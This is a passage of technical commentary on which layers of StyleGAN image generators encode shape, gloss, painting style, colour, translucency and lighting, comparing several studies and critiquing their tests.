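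A high score also doesn't prove that a layer represents gloss separately from the other properties. Suppose a layer's code were a single number, the sum of a shape number and the gloss level. A code of 9 could then mean shape 3 with gloss 6 or shape 9 with gloss 0, but anyone who knew the shape could calculate the gloss exactly. The formula treats the shape as known, so this code would get the highest possible score even though it mixes shape and gloss.

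### The map of 16 layers

The corrected scores divide the layers as follows:

| Property | Layers (from 0) | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and illumination | 0–5 | 4×4 to 16×16 |
| Gloss | 6 | 32×32 |
| Painting style | 8 | 64×64 |
| Colour | 9–15 | 64×64 to 512×512 |

Changing the codes gives a matching result. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues started from the code of one painted object and changed a few layers at a time. Changes to the early layers altered the object's shape and the light falling on it. Changes to layers 6–8 altered its shininess or the painting style, and changes to the late layers recoloured it. This check is important because it shows that the generator responds to the codes at these layers. However, the evidence consists of example images, and the labels would have allowed a stricter test. One could replace only the layer-6 code of a matte teapot with that of the same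 teapot at high gloss, then compare the output with the known glossy version.

Yang and colleagues made a room's decoration look glossier by changing layers 6–11 of the room generator. That range includes the gloss layer found here, which gives some support for this location.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also used the middle codes to control a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL. The codes supplied gloss and painting style, while a text prompt supplied shape, colour and illumination. In a study, 21 people arranged sets of five images from matte to glossy. They put 79% of this system's images in exactly the right position, compared with 66% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 43% for Artist-Inator. The middle codes therefore encode a kind of gloss that people can see, although the test doesn't isolate the effect of layer 6.

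### Two further tests of gloss

To find out how layer 6 arranges the seven gloss levels, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to train linear models that predict gloss from that layer's 512 numbers alone. They tested each model on images left out of its training. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true levels, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

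This result removes the doubt about mixed codes. The linear model could put the gloss levels in order without being given an object's shape, style or colour. Gloss must therefore lie mostly along one direction of the layer-6 code, and that direction must be the same for charcoal, ink and oil.

The test was still fairly easy because, unless whole shapes were left out of training, the training images already included each test object at other gloss levels and in other colours. Training on charcoal and oil and testing on ink would show whether the direction also works in a new style.

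In the second test, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues examined which layers a prediction of gloss depends on. They trained a linear model to predict gloss from the codes of all 16 layers, then shuffled one layer's codes at a time between images and measured the drop in $R^2$, the share of the variation in gloss that the model explains. Shuffling layer 6 caused the largest drop.

They take this to mean that layer 6 contains information about gloss that the other layers can't replace. But the test can't quite show that, because the model keeps its old weights after the shuffle. If layers 6 and 7 held identical copies of the gloss level and the model gave each half the weight, shuffling layer 6 would lower $R^2$ from 1 to 0.5, even though layer 7 alone would be enough for a perfect prediction. Retraining the model without layer 6 would show whether the other layers can replace it. The shuffling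 test does show that this model relies on layer 6 more than on any other layer, which agrees with the information scores.

### How far the map may extend

Each property has only a few values, which makes it easier to identify. The generator was trained on just 20 shapes, so its early layers might hold something closer to a list of 20 objects than a general description of shape. Likewise, with only four illuminations, it might represent lighting as little more than which side of the object is dark.

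Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also trained models on two to five painting styles. A measure of how smoothly the images change with the code stayed at about 54 to 55, while a measure of how widely the codes spread out rose from 11.13 with two styles to 22.13 with five. The researchers conclude that the method can handle more styles. These measures describe the code space as a whole, so they don't show whether gloss would stay in layer 6.

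### Translucent soap and human judgements

Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2023) found a very similar division of layers using photographs. In *Unsupervised learning reveals interpretable latent representations for translucency perception*, they trained a StyleGAN2 and a pSp encoder on 8,085 photographs of 60 soaps. Some were clear glycerin soaps and others were milky and nearly opaque. They number the generator's 18 layers from 1, but the numbers below start from 0 to match the gloss study.

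Researchers paired images of soaps and gradually replaced one image's codes with the other's at only some of the layers. Twenty people looked at 450 of the resulting sequences and chose the most prominent change from four options: shape or orientation, colour, material, and lighting. They chose shape or orientation about 97% of the time for layers 0–5, and colour about 73% for layers 9–17.

At layers 6–8, people chose material about 75% of the time when one soap was opaque and the other translucent, but only about 35% of the time when both were opaque or both were translucent. In those cases they often chose lighting or colour instead, so these layers affect more than translucency.

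Liao and colleagues also compared each layer's codes with people's ratings of translucency. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier on 1,000 photographs to separate milky soaps from glycerin ones. They then used distance from the classifier's boundary to predict how translucent each of 150 generated soaps would look. The predictions agreed best with the ratings at layers 6–8. In their examples, moving the layer-8 code across the boundary made a soap more or less translucent without changing its shape, while a similar edit at layer 11 had little effect on the material.

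The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The gloss labels are exact, but they record the roughness of a rendered surface, not how shiny it looks to people. The soap study uses human judgements and real photographs, but has less control over lighting and shape.

Their agreement is still not fully independent, because both used the same type of encoder. In the soap study, the encoder computed the codes for layers 0–2 from its coarsest features, for layers 3–6 from intermediate ones, and for layers 7–17 from its finest. This arrangement could influence which layers' codes hold information about a material, independently of the generator.

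Later work fine-tuned the soap generator on other materials. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* describes versions for rocks and squishy toys, and *Material recognition from cross-category morphing* reports training them on 3,180 and 1,900 photographs. Both versions started from the soap generator's weights, so if their layers are divided in the same way, they may have inherited that division.

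In the soap study, Liao and colleagues examined the small intermediate images from the colour-output layers. Signs of translucency appeared at 32×32 and 64×64, but highlights were clearly visible only at 128×128. This seems to conflict with the gloss result, since the gloss code acts at 32×32. The two findings are compatible if the layer-6 code sets how shiny the surface should be and later layers draw the highlight. A broad, painted highlight may also fit on a coarser grid than a sharp reflection on wet soap.

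### Why illumination appears in different layers

Layers 0–5 represent illumination for the painted objects, whereas Yang and colleagues found that layers 6–11 were best for changing indoor lighting. The two studies probably measured different things.

In *Artist-Inator*, the four illuminations come from moving one light around the object. The gloss study also uses four illuminations, and its example of a lighting prompt is "illuminated from the right", so they probably differ mainly in direction too. Moving the light makes one whole side of an object bright and the other dark. A late style can produce this change only if some of its incoming channels already distinguish the two sides, and early layers are well placed to establish that difference.

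The room study's score for indoor lighting mixes lit lamps, brightness and warmth. A later layer can change much of this by strengthening or recolouring existing features.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither study varied the light's direction and brightness separately. Liao and colleagues provide a partial test. In their examples, changing layers 3–5 rotated the light's direction, as shown by the position and shape of the soap's shadow. Changing layers 6–8 altered the lighting environment, such as the strength of the light from behind. They judged this from images and didn't ask the observers about the two effects separately, but the order matches the hypothesis's prediction.

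The results for faces are more complicated. *StyleRig* (2020) describes a network that gives one generated face the pose, expression or lighting of another by changing the first face's StyleGAN codes. Across 2,500 edits, the direction of the light depended mostly on codes at medium resolutions, while codes at fine resolutions were important for the overall colour scheme. The lighting edits in *StyleFlow*, made at layers 7–11, also included direction. The method describes lighting with nine numbers, called spherical harmonic coefficients. The first gives the overall brightness, and the next three mainly give the direction.

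| Study | Images | What "lighting" means | Layers (from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues | Painted objects | Four illuminations, probably different directions | 0–5 |
| Liao and colleagues | Soaps | Direction, seen from the shadow | 3–5 |
| Liao and colleagues | Soaps | Environment, such as backlighting | 6–8 |
| *StyleRig* | Faces | Direction | Medium resolutions |
| *StyleFlow* | Faces | Direction and brightness together | 7–11 |
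| Yang and colleagues | Rooms | A classifier's score for indoor lighting | 6–11 |

The range for faces may be later partly because people editing the light avoid the early layers, which also control pose. StyleFlow also expected lighting to be in the later layers before looking for the best range.

Faces may also be easier to relight at later layers because they all have roughly the same shape and position. A face generator could have channels that are active on the left cheek and the left side of the nose, and a later style could brighten that side by strengthening them. Nobody seems to have looked for such channels, which would be harder to learn with 20 different shapes.

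Within a single generator, the direction of light therefore seems to be set in earlier layers than its brightness and colour. The stronger rule that direction belongs to the early layers fits the evidence less well. Both the soap study and StyleRig support this order, although they place direction at somewhat different depths. The latent directions that Bhattad and colleagues found for lighting in bedrooms could test it further. If it holds, applying the latent direction for window light only at the early layers should move the shadows, while applying it only at the late layers should mainly make the room brighter or warmer.
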